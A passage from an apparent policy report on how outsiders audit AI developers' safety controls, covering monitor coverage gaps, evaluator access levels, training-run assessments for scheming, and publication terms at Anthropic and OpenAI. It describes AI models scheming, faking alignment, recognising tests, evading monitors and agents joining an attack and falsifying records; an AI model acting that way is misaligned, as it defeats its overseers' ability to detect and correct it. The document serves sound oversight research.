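The result for inside testing depends heavily on its 30% miss rate, and a real test could easily do worse. A tester can't find a gap in a system that the agreement excludes. If only half of the serious gaps are in scope, and the tester misses 30% of those, 195 of the 300 flawed controls will pass. A clean result then leaves a 22% chance of a gap. Most of the advantage over the questionnaire is gone, even though the tester is just as skilled.

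The result also depends on the reviewer's starting estimate. If the reviewer initially puts the chance of a serious gap at 60%, a clean inside test with the original miss rate lowers it to 31%, which is slightly higher than the starting estimate in the first example.

If the chance again starts at 30%, two clean tests would bring it down to about 4%, provided their mistakes were independent. But a second tester who reads the same documents and talks to the same engineers may miss the same things, so someone with a different background would be a better choice, even if that person were no more skilled.

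None of this defines a serious gap, and the definition can determine whether a test counts as clean. Both real tests found weaknesses, so neither was clean in the ordinary sense. But the Anthropic test counts as clean if a gap is serious only when it severely undermines the company's main claims. A reviewer should settle the definition before the test starts, because afterwards the company will have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

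### Estimating the gaps that nobody found

Two testers can estimate how many gaps they both missed by working separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

In another invented example, the first tester finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists. The second tester has therefore found 4 of the first tester's 12, or one third. If the second tester found one third of all the gaps in the system, the 10 on the second list are one third of the total:

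12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the testers found 18 different gaps (12 + 10 − 4), so an estimated 12 remain unfound. Fixing every gap in both reports would leave the system with 40% of its original gaps.

Because the lists are so short, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the testers decide that one of the 4 matches is really two separate gaps, the lists share only 3, and the estimate rises to 40 gaps, with 21 unfound. If the lists share 5, the estimate falls to 24, with 7 unfound.

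The method also assumes that every gap is equally easy to find, which is certainly false. When the lists overlap because some gaps are easy to find, the system looks more thoroughly tested than it is. Suppose 3 of the 4 shared gaps were obvious enough that any tester would have found them. Without those 3, the lists contain 9 and 7 gaps with 1 in common, which gives an estimate of 63. Adding the obvious ones back makes 66 gaps, of which 48 are still unfound.

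Testers who share ideas also make the estimate too low, because their lists become more alike. If they divide the system between them, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate comes out too high. Repairs during the test can also make it too high, since the second tester can't find a fault that engineers have already fixed. Anthropic fixed one of Rein's discoveries within a day, which was good for security but would have spoiled this kind of count.

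The calculation can't be done for either real exercise. Rein worked alone at Anthropic, so there was no second list, and at OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman produced a joint report. If two testers kept separate lists for their first week, they could make a rough estimate with almost no extra work. A company could also compare a tester's findings with its own list of known faults, provided the tester had not seen that list. OpenAI's staff and the testers both identified the fault in Codex coverage, but the testers had been talking to the staff, so the match is weak evidence of how thorough either group was.

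The estimate counts gaps but doesn't measure how serious they are. Twelve undiscovered gaps might all be trivial, or one of them might let an agent switch off the monitor.

### Where asking works better

A questionnaire can reach many companies at once, while each inside test examined part of one company's controls. A government that wants to know which developers have no internal monitoring at all would waste testers' time by sending them to find out, because most companies would probably answer a questionnaire truthfully, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

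Companies are also easier to compare when they all answer the same questions at the same time. The reviewer's choices, as well as the method, affect whether readers get a comparison. METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on abilities or safety, partly because it needs good relations with them. The Future of Life Institute had much weaker evidence about internal controls but published a grade for every company.

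A developer's answers are also hard to replace as a source on its intentions. A tester can find out what a monitor does today, but can't tell from the code whether the company plans to extend it, what would make the company stop using a model, or whether the company meant to reward a certain style of reasoning during training. A reviewer who doesn't know the company's plans could easily recommend a repair that engineers were about to finish, or assume that a weakness would last.

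A written argument is similarly useful when the company changes its systems. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed assumptions that would have to hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since such a company might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. A tester who spends a few weeks inside the company finds out whether a control worked during that time, but may not know which future change would break it.

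### Five claims and four kinds of evidence

The table compares what each kind of evidence can contribute to the five claims a developer makes when it calls a safety control adequate. The last column assumes an investigation that is allowed to examine the safeguards, which METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not.

| Claim about the control | Developer's answers | Review of a risk report | Inside test | Incident investigation |
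|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Good evidence of the policy, weaker evidence of a running system | More detail, and internal documents if the developer shares them | Strong, because testers see it running | Strong for the time of the incident |
| It covers the activity that matters | Weak, unless staff already know of a gap and disclose it | Reviewers can question a figure but usually can't check it | Strongest, if the company has kept the necessary logs | Can expose an unmonitored route, but not the overall share |
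| It flags harmful behaviour reliably | Weak | Reviewers can criticise the developer's own tests | A success rate, but only for the attacks testers try | Proof of a miss, but no rate |
| Staff respond in time | Good for the procedure, weak for actual speed | Fair, if the developer supplies response times | Strong, if testers run unannounced drills | One real response, under real conditions |
| It will still work after the next change | Best source for the company's plans, and easy to repeat | Can set out the conditions under which the argument holds | Weak, unless testers return | Weak, though it can show whether an earlier repair held |

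## What access a reviewer needs to find each kind of gap

A tester inside a company can check more than a reviewer using a questionnaire, but only where the company gives access to the relevant evidence. A tester who can read a monitor's code but not its logs can explain how the monitor should work, but has to ask an employee whether it has been working. Companies can grant or refuse each kind of access separately, so readers can infer little from the phrase "inside access" about what a reviewer could have found.

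Six kinds of access matter in the case of the coding agent that finds a password. With access to the model, a reviewer can give the agent tasks and read its answers, ideally along with its written reasoning. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training, and comparing them can show when a bad behavior appeared. Code and configuration show how engineers have set up the controls, such as which sessions go to the monitor and which files the agent may open. Logs record which sessions actually arrived, which ones the monitor flagged and when somebody responded. Staff can explain mismatches between the code and the logs, and may mention a tool that appears in neither. The sixth kind is time, which limits how much of the other five a reviewer can use.

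More of one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. A reviewer with a complete copy of the agent's model might still not know whether anyone is on duty on Sundays.

### Levels of access to a model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary to make it concrete. The vocabulary separates what an evaluator can do with the model, what the evaluator learns about it, and how long the evaluation lasts.

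With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. If an agent would choose a harmful option once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access needs thousands of attempts to measure that rate, but one who can see the probabilities can read it directly when the choice comes down to a single word.

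Information about the model can include its training data, its settings in use, the developer's own test results and details of its safety measures. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
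| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Reported time frames for testing range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer evaluation gives testers time to design methods for the particular model, find mistakes in their tests and run them again. Hurried evaluators may overestimate an ability or miss one, so more time can make a model look either less or more dangerous.

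Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 corresponds to what the EU code calls "best practice". On their reading, a company could meet that standard without letting evaluators see any of the model's internals.

The access levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, but an adequacy review needs other kinds of evidence. An evaluator with AL3 access might understand the agent thoroughly and have read the monitor's design, but never have seen how long alerts wait for a response.

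### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves, and that depends on more than the reviewer's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate this confidence.

At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For the coding agent, the auditor might reasonably conclude that its monitoring works as described, provided the company's information is correct. They recommend this level as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

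An AAL-2 audit requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risk more broadly across the company. The auditor could then draw some conclusions about the company's internal use of agents as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They could rule out deception by the company about anything important only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet, and want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research to make them feasible. Until then, any favourable verdict depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

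The proposed access for auditors includes records of how a company allocates its computing power, which could help expose deception. For example, if a company told auditors about four large training runs but used enough computing power for five, it would need to explain the difference.

The completed tests at Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit this scale neatly. The testers saw far more of the monitoring than outsiders usually do, which suggests AAL-2, but they did not assess risk across the company. A reader who knew only that the testers had "deep access" could easily think they reached a broader conclusion than they did.

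### The evidence for each gap

A reviewer looking for one kind of gap may not need deep access to everything. The table lists the least access that would normally be enough to find each kind.

| Gap | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no policy for a risk | Internal policy documents | A public summary may leave out a policy that exists |
| The monitor does not see all agent activity | Configuration and logs | Configuration shows only what should reach the monitor |
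| The monitor misses harmful actions | Test runs on the live monitor | Past alerts include only what it caught |
| Staff respond too slowly | Alert records and interviews | A written procedure gives the target time, not the actual one |
| Training rewarded bad behaviour | Training data and checkpoints | The finished model may no longer show the behaviour, or may hide it |
| A control stops working later | Repeat visits, with regular data in between | A single visit covers a single period |

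To measure coverage, a tester needs session counts from two separate systems. Suppose the software that launches agents recorded 40,000 sessions last week, and the monitor recorded 37,200. The monitor covered at most 93% of sessions, and the tester can start by finding out what the other 2,800 have in common. If the company kept only the monitor's log, the tester could not make this comparison, because that log has no entries for sessions that never reached the monitor. The testers at OpenAI could give only a rough figure for the fault in Codex coverage because logs were missing.

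To test detection, a reviewer needs time as much as permission. A monitor that catches all 30 harmful actions a tester plants may still miss about 10% of such actions, because a monitor with that miss rate would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). To bring the plausible miss rate down to about 1%, the tester would need about 300 catches in a row. Repeating this for several kinds of action takes either a long visit or software that can generate and run the cases. The tester can do much of this work on a copy of the monitor, but some of it requires the live one, because tests on a copy won't reveal whether the real monitor fails when overloaded.

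The table pairs alert records with interviews because the records need interpretation. In an invented example, staff close 200 alerts in a median time of six minutes, but 15 of the alerts stay open from Friday evening until Monday. An employee could explain that nobody works on alerts at weekends. Another might admit that people close routine alerts in batches without reading them, in which case the six-minute median would be little evidence that staff review alerts quickly.

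Later decay is the hardest gap for a single team to find, however much access it has. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, a tester who visits every six months will arrive, on average, about three months after it appeared. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes quickly. A daily comparison of the two session counts would be an easy automated check.

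A control can also become inadequate without any change by the company. A monitor that was once good enough may become too weak after someone publishes a better method of attack. AISI, the British AI Security Institute, lists occasions for testing a model again, including new tools, further training, longer inputs, and outside research that helps people get more out of an existing model or get past its safeguards.

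### The 2024 case against query-only audits

The argument over access was first about access to models rather than to companies. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) is a short note on a joint paper with the same title. Evaluations at the time often looked only at a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo argued that rigorous evaluations should also look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does, and that this would justify more confidence in claims that a model is safe.

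If the coding agent leaves the password alone in a test, its output does not show whether it would do the same outside one, and repeating the test many times may not help. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) again argued for evaluations that go beyond black-box methods, and considered how to secure them when evaluators work remotely.

The possibility that the agent recognises the test has since become a practical problem. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Apollo Research (May 2026) argued that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason.

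Other researchers have doubts about model tests for simpler reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results show much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from one model to a whole system and then to many agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Her point is a reason not to rely on tests of a model alone, but it also means that a review of a whole company will produce less precise results.

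The 2024 argument still holds for what it covered. But the fault that misfiled agent traffic at Anthropic was in the company's systems, not in the model, so white-box access to a perfect copy of the agent would not have revealed it.

### Why Apollo wants to see the training

By September 2026, Apollo Research was arguing for access to the company as well as the model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly criticises testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Like METR before it, Apollo objects that such tests come too late to prevent harm inside the company. It also points out that they leave out the company's controls and that models may recognise the tests.

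Apollo also claimed that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. This is largely right. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no pre-release test would have included it. But a good final test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part, might have shown that the model would join an attack, though not that agents would find each other through a shared software service.

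Apollo Research's greatest concern is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) sets out two conditions that must both hold for a test of the finished model to miss scheming. The model must be careful enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour while its developers could still stop it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for reviewers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. If either condition fails, reviewers have a chance of finding robust evidence of the hidden goal.

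A model's misbehavior might be easier to catch during training, before the model has learned to hide it. Apollo wants outside reviewers to examine the later stages of training, when the developer turns a general model into a product, and proposes three ways to do so.

In checkpoint tests, evaluators examine saved versions of the model for signs, such as power-seeking, that rise and then disappear from view. They need the model's raw written reasoning but not its training data. The developer could run a fixed set of tests for them or let them question the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because an evaluator who notices something odd can follow it up.

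Data inspections go further by letting evaluators examine the examples the model learned to imitate, the tasks it practised on, the rules for rewarding it and the records of its attempts. Only this can show whether training rewarded scheming. Apollo gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that pretended in experiments to be better aligned than it was. Those results would be much more worrying if the model had done the same on the tasks used to train the real model, because training would then have repeatedly rewarded the pretence. The source of the problem also matters, because a company can remove one bad dataset far more easily than a general pressure across hundreds of practice tasks.

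A process review covers the developer's decisions. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if they repeat it often enough, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. An inspector who looked at each dataset separately might find nothing wrong, so Apollo wants developers to record what they saw each time and what they did about it.

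Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is substantially easier to detect during training, and that some scheming might be undetectable at every stage. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access. Nor does anyone know how much corrective training is too much. Apollo also intends to provide the assessments it recommends. Its argument that developers have weak incentives to look for hidden problems is still persuasive. Engineers will want to fix a reward error that makes a model worse at coding, but a model that has learned to conceal its goals may seem to work well.

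### Claims that evaluators try to disprove

Access to training data and internal records could leave evaluators with far more material than they can read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses this by organising the work around the developer's safety claims. The developer states what it believes to be true, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it and publish an assessment. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody considers their findings when making decisions.

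For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make with confidence. Subversion here means a model's attempt to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors.

The developer has to claim that training did not encourage subversion, which evaluators can check with training data and checkpoints. It also has to claim that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion. To check this, evaluators need the model, enough time and preferably a view of its internals. They need the company's logs to check the claim that no model has ever attempted subversion during internal use. They need access to the monitor and the model's written reasoning to check the claim that someone would detect subversive reasoning.

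Framing the work this way makes it clear when evaluators have failed to reach a conclusion. It also shows that some claims are harder to confirm than to disprove. Evaluators could disprove the claim about internal use with a single transcript, but to confirm it they would have to know what happened in every session, including those that never reached the monitor. A coverage gap therefore weakens this claim even if nobody finds any subversion. However, a developer's list of claims may omit a risk, as a risk report can, so evaluators also need some freedom to look at things no claim mentions.

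Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has led to a dispute over access. In December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the audit's whole scope as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

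The largest run is a sensible start, but it cannot support all four claims. Even if Apollo found that this run did not reward subversion, the model might have learned it in earlier training. Training transcripts would not establish what agents did while employees used them for ordinary work. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing, but more useful to readers than a clean result that covered only part of the question.

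### What deeper access costs

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to give reviewers access, because it can expose trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes two kinds. Some, such as training data and large collections of written reasoning, are valuable mainly in bulk, because a competitor could train its own model on them. Others, such as an improvement to a training method, fit in a few sentences. These are harder to protect, because a company can stop an evaluator from copying a million transcripts but can't make the evaluator forget a method.

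Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies might pass on such knowledge without meaning to. They also warn that grey-box access can reveal more than a company intends, since people have worked out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker.

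Evaluators also have to keep this information safe. The key that METR reported stolen in 2026 only gave access to public AI models. Losing a key to an unreleased model would have been more serious. So would losing a private report like the 61-page one on OpenAI's monitoring, because it would save an attacker the work of finding the weaknesses. Apollo Research says in its published norms that it shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in its account of the problems with capability evaluations that as developers improve their own security, they may become less willing to let information leave the company at all.

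Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them in advance, it could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the results would then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that access arrangements have to protect the privacy of both sides.

Reviews also take up the time of staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions, supervise visitors and check what they take away. The people who know a system best are usually busy changing it. Even the narrow exercise at OpenAI involved interviews with about a dozen people, and a review of the whole company would need many more. Testing a finished model can also delay its release. Apollo expects reviews of training to avoid this, because evaluators can work while the model is still being trained.

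The shortage of reviewers may be the tightest limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, describes the supply of outside assessors as "relatively nascent". When Anthropic gave a METR team employee-level access in October 2026, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In comments carried by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

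AI tools can help with the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but evaluators then have to check the tools. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tests are also becoming expensive. Several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on a single hacking benchmark, excluding the engineers' work.

Training more reviewers would help. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and teams drawn from several organisations. But each additional reviewer could also leak secrets. Sharing a few specialists between companies limits how many people know each secret, but makes it more likely that one of them will carry it to a competitor.

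### What the safeguards take away

Most protections for the company make the review weaker in some way, though not always by much.

For secrets that are valuable in bulk, a company can require evaluators to work on its own machines and limit how much data leaves them. This is probably the best compromise available. Evaluators can still read the original material, but they may lose their usual tools, and colleagues elsewhere can't repeat the analysis. After the visit, the evaluators can't go back to the data to check doubts that come up while writing.

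A developer can disclose even less of its data by running the evaluators' tests itself and returning only the scores. Apollo suggests this for inspecting training data, but says evaluators would almost certainly need some of the raw text to adapt their tests to a particular model. As a compromise, the developer could return only the highest-scoring examples and those on which the automatic graders disagree most. The evaluators would still have to trust that the developer had run the right test on the right data, and the developer would learn what the test was.

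Developers could also show evaluators only part of the training. Apollo proposes choosing two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and sharing only the data used between them. Evaluators could also practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value. Both options are good ways to develop methods and build trust, but they can't support a conclusion about the rest of the current run.

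Many industries give visitors access only to what their task requires, often with an escort, temporary accounts and a record of every file they open. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing such practices. But limiting access to what the task requires can seriously hinder a reviewer looking for unknown gaps, because someone has to decide in advance what is relevant. The Hugging Face investigators found the falsified records only after OpenAI had stopped selecting transcripts by known signs of the attack. Escorts may also make employees less frank.

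Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection for secrets that someone can remember. They don't reduce the reviewer's access, but the public sees less of the evidence. Software might eventually let evaluators analyse material without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues report that such tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations. Some also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

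To save staff time, a company can appoint one person to coordinate the review, and both sides can start from standard terms instead of negotiating new ones. The coordinator should not be the only person who answers questions, or the review will turn back into a questionnaire.

Apollo argues that companies in other fields have solved much of the problem of sharing confidential information with outsiders. Financial auditors see information that could move share prices, chip factories handle the designs of competing customers, and security firms examine critical code. The comparison is fair for most of the evidence about monitoring. Session counts and response times contain hardly any commercial secrets, although the sessions themselves may include valuable code. Training data and methods are much more sensitive, so a company may have a legitimate reason to withhold them, but that reason would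 not justify withholding the number of agent sessions that never reached its monitor.

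## Who selects and pays the reviewer, and who controls what is published

A reviewer can find a serious gap and still be unable to tell anyone outside the developer about it. The agreement between the reviewer and the developer usually determines what the developer can cut from the report and whether readers learn of the cuts. In most reviews so far, the developer has also chosen the reviewer, and in some it has paid the reviewer.

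### Silent exit and unmarked redactions

METR let companies withdraw silently from its *Frontier Risk Report*, so readers can't know whether another company started alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and then left. Silent withdrawals could make serious gaps look much rarer than they are. For example, if ten companies joined such an exercise and two of the three with a serious gap left after reading their private reports, the public report would show a serious gap at one company in eight instead of three in ten, even if every statement in it were true.

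METR marked a company's redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The report omits, without a note, several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR assured readers that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance helps readers who have the same question as METR, but those who wanted to know whether one company's monitoring was worse than another's might have needed some of the details that METR considered unimportant.

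No company could veto the public report. METR sent the participants a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

The companies influenced the report even without a veto. METR writes that it depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this affected both the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller judgement calls, such as how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is reasonable editing, but METR might have applied a lower standard to flattering claims, and readers cannot check. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on its summary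 argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### What the companies promised and what evaluators wanted

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*.

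OpenAI's contracts had been much stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models, anything testers discovered by using those models, and the terms of the agreement. A tester who saw an unreleased model disable a monitor would have needed OpenAI's permission to report it or to describe the contract's terms. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to work that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had published after such reviews.

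Evaluators responded to the September pledges with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* later reported more than 200 signatories. Some signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have both experience of the terms and a stake in them.

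The letter contains five minimum conditions. The first is independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and no developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business or makes their payment depend on their findings. The second is that each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree. The third requires openness about methods, access and terms, and prompt, unfiltered contact between evaluators and the company's board. Developers could request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The fourth protects evaluators from lawsuits and other retaliation for unflattering findings, and calls for funding that would continue despite a dispute. The fifth gives evaluators as much access as highly privileged employees have, including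 private conversations with staff.

The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, as an example of such terms. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early case of adoption. That report allowed silent exits and left most redactions unmarked, so a review linked to AEF-1 may not meet all five of the letter's conditions.

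On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted assessments of how unreleased models behave to include access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, to show the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. It also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

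### Why developers want control

Two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

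Both companies were seeking valuations that depend partly on trade secrets, which evaluators might take to a rival. But commercially valuable facts can also be important for judging risk. For example, the way a developer rewarded its agents during training might be both a method worth copying and the reason the agents cheat.

The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators inside one company from working at a second company at the same time. Such a ban would reduce leaks, but evaluators could not compare companies directly, and a small organisation might come to depend on a single developer for its access. Anthropic and METR took the less drastic step of keeping the METR team inside Anthropic separate from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire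 taire* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the risk from misaligned models.

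The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic excluded architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The exclusion probably has little effect on a review of monitoring, but it could matter more when judging whether a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. METR had based its judgement on that question partly on how the models were built.

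Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing the redacted text. METR said its report would openly describe its scope, access and limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

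The reviewer's right to object in public is valuable because it gives the developer a reason not to redact, though readers still can't judge whether the reviewer or the developer is right. Even a narrow category of permitted redactions can cover most of a report if the report is about that subject, as the heavy cuts to METR's November study of research speed suggest.

METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

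| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Employee-level | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or report. In October, Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

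Starting a new partner with a small project makes sense for security, but it is less clear why the partner should also need approval to publish. SecureBio's review of an Anthropic report had already been published. Evaluators in the first tier also have a reason to avoid offending a company that decides whether to promote them to a higher one. Anthropic's own four criteria for a good evaluator are expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish, and SecureBio's arrangement does not fully meet the last.

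### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Each organisation has its own task and terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected from the announcements.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Access | Publication |
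|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No length announced | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings after redaction |
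| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; approved researchers | No results on models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | No length announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

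METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and change its experiments as it learns more. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitors than the one in July and August, but have not settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include studying how test results affect decisions to release a model.

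Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely for being unfavourable. OpenAI can also remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect those conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

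A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitor was off for a week in June. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If nobody had kept the logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule gives some protection against rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI the most control over whether the engineer's account is published when there is no other record, which is also when the account is most useful.

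Unpublished findings could still reach people with authority over OpenAI's management. OpenAI said that the committee overseeing safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive full reports and could speak directly with the assessors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026).

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

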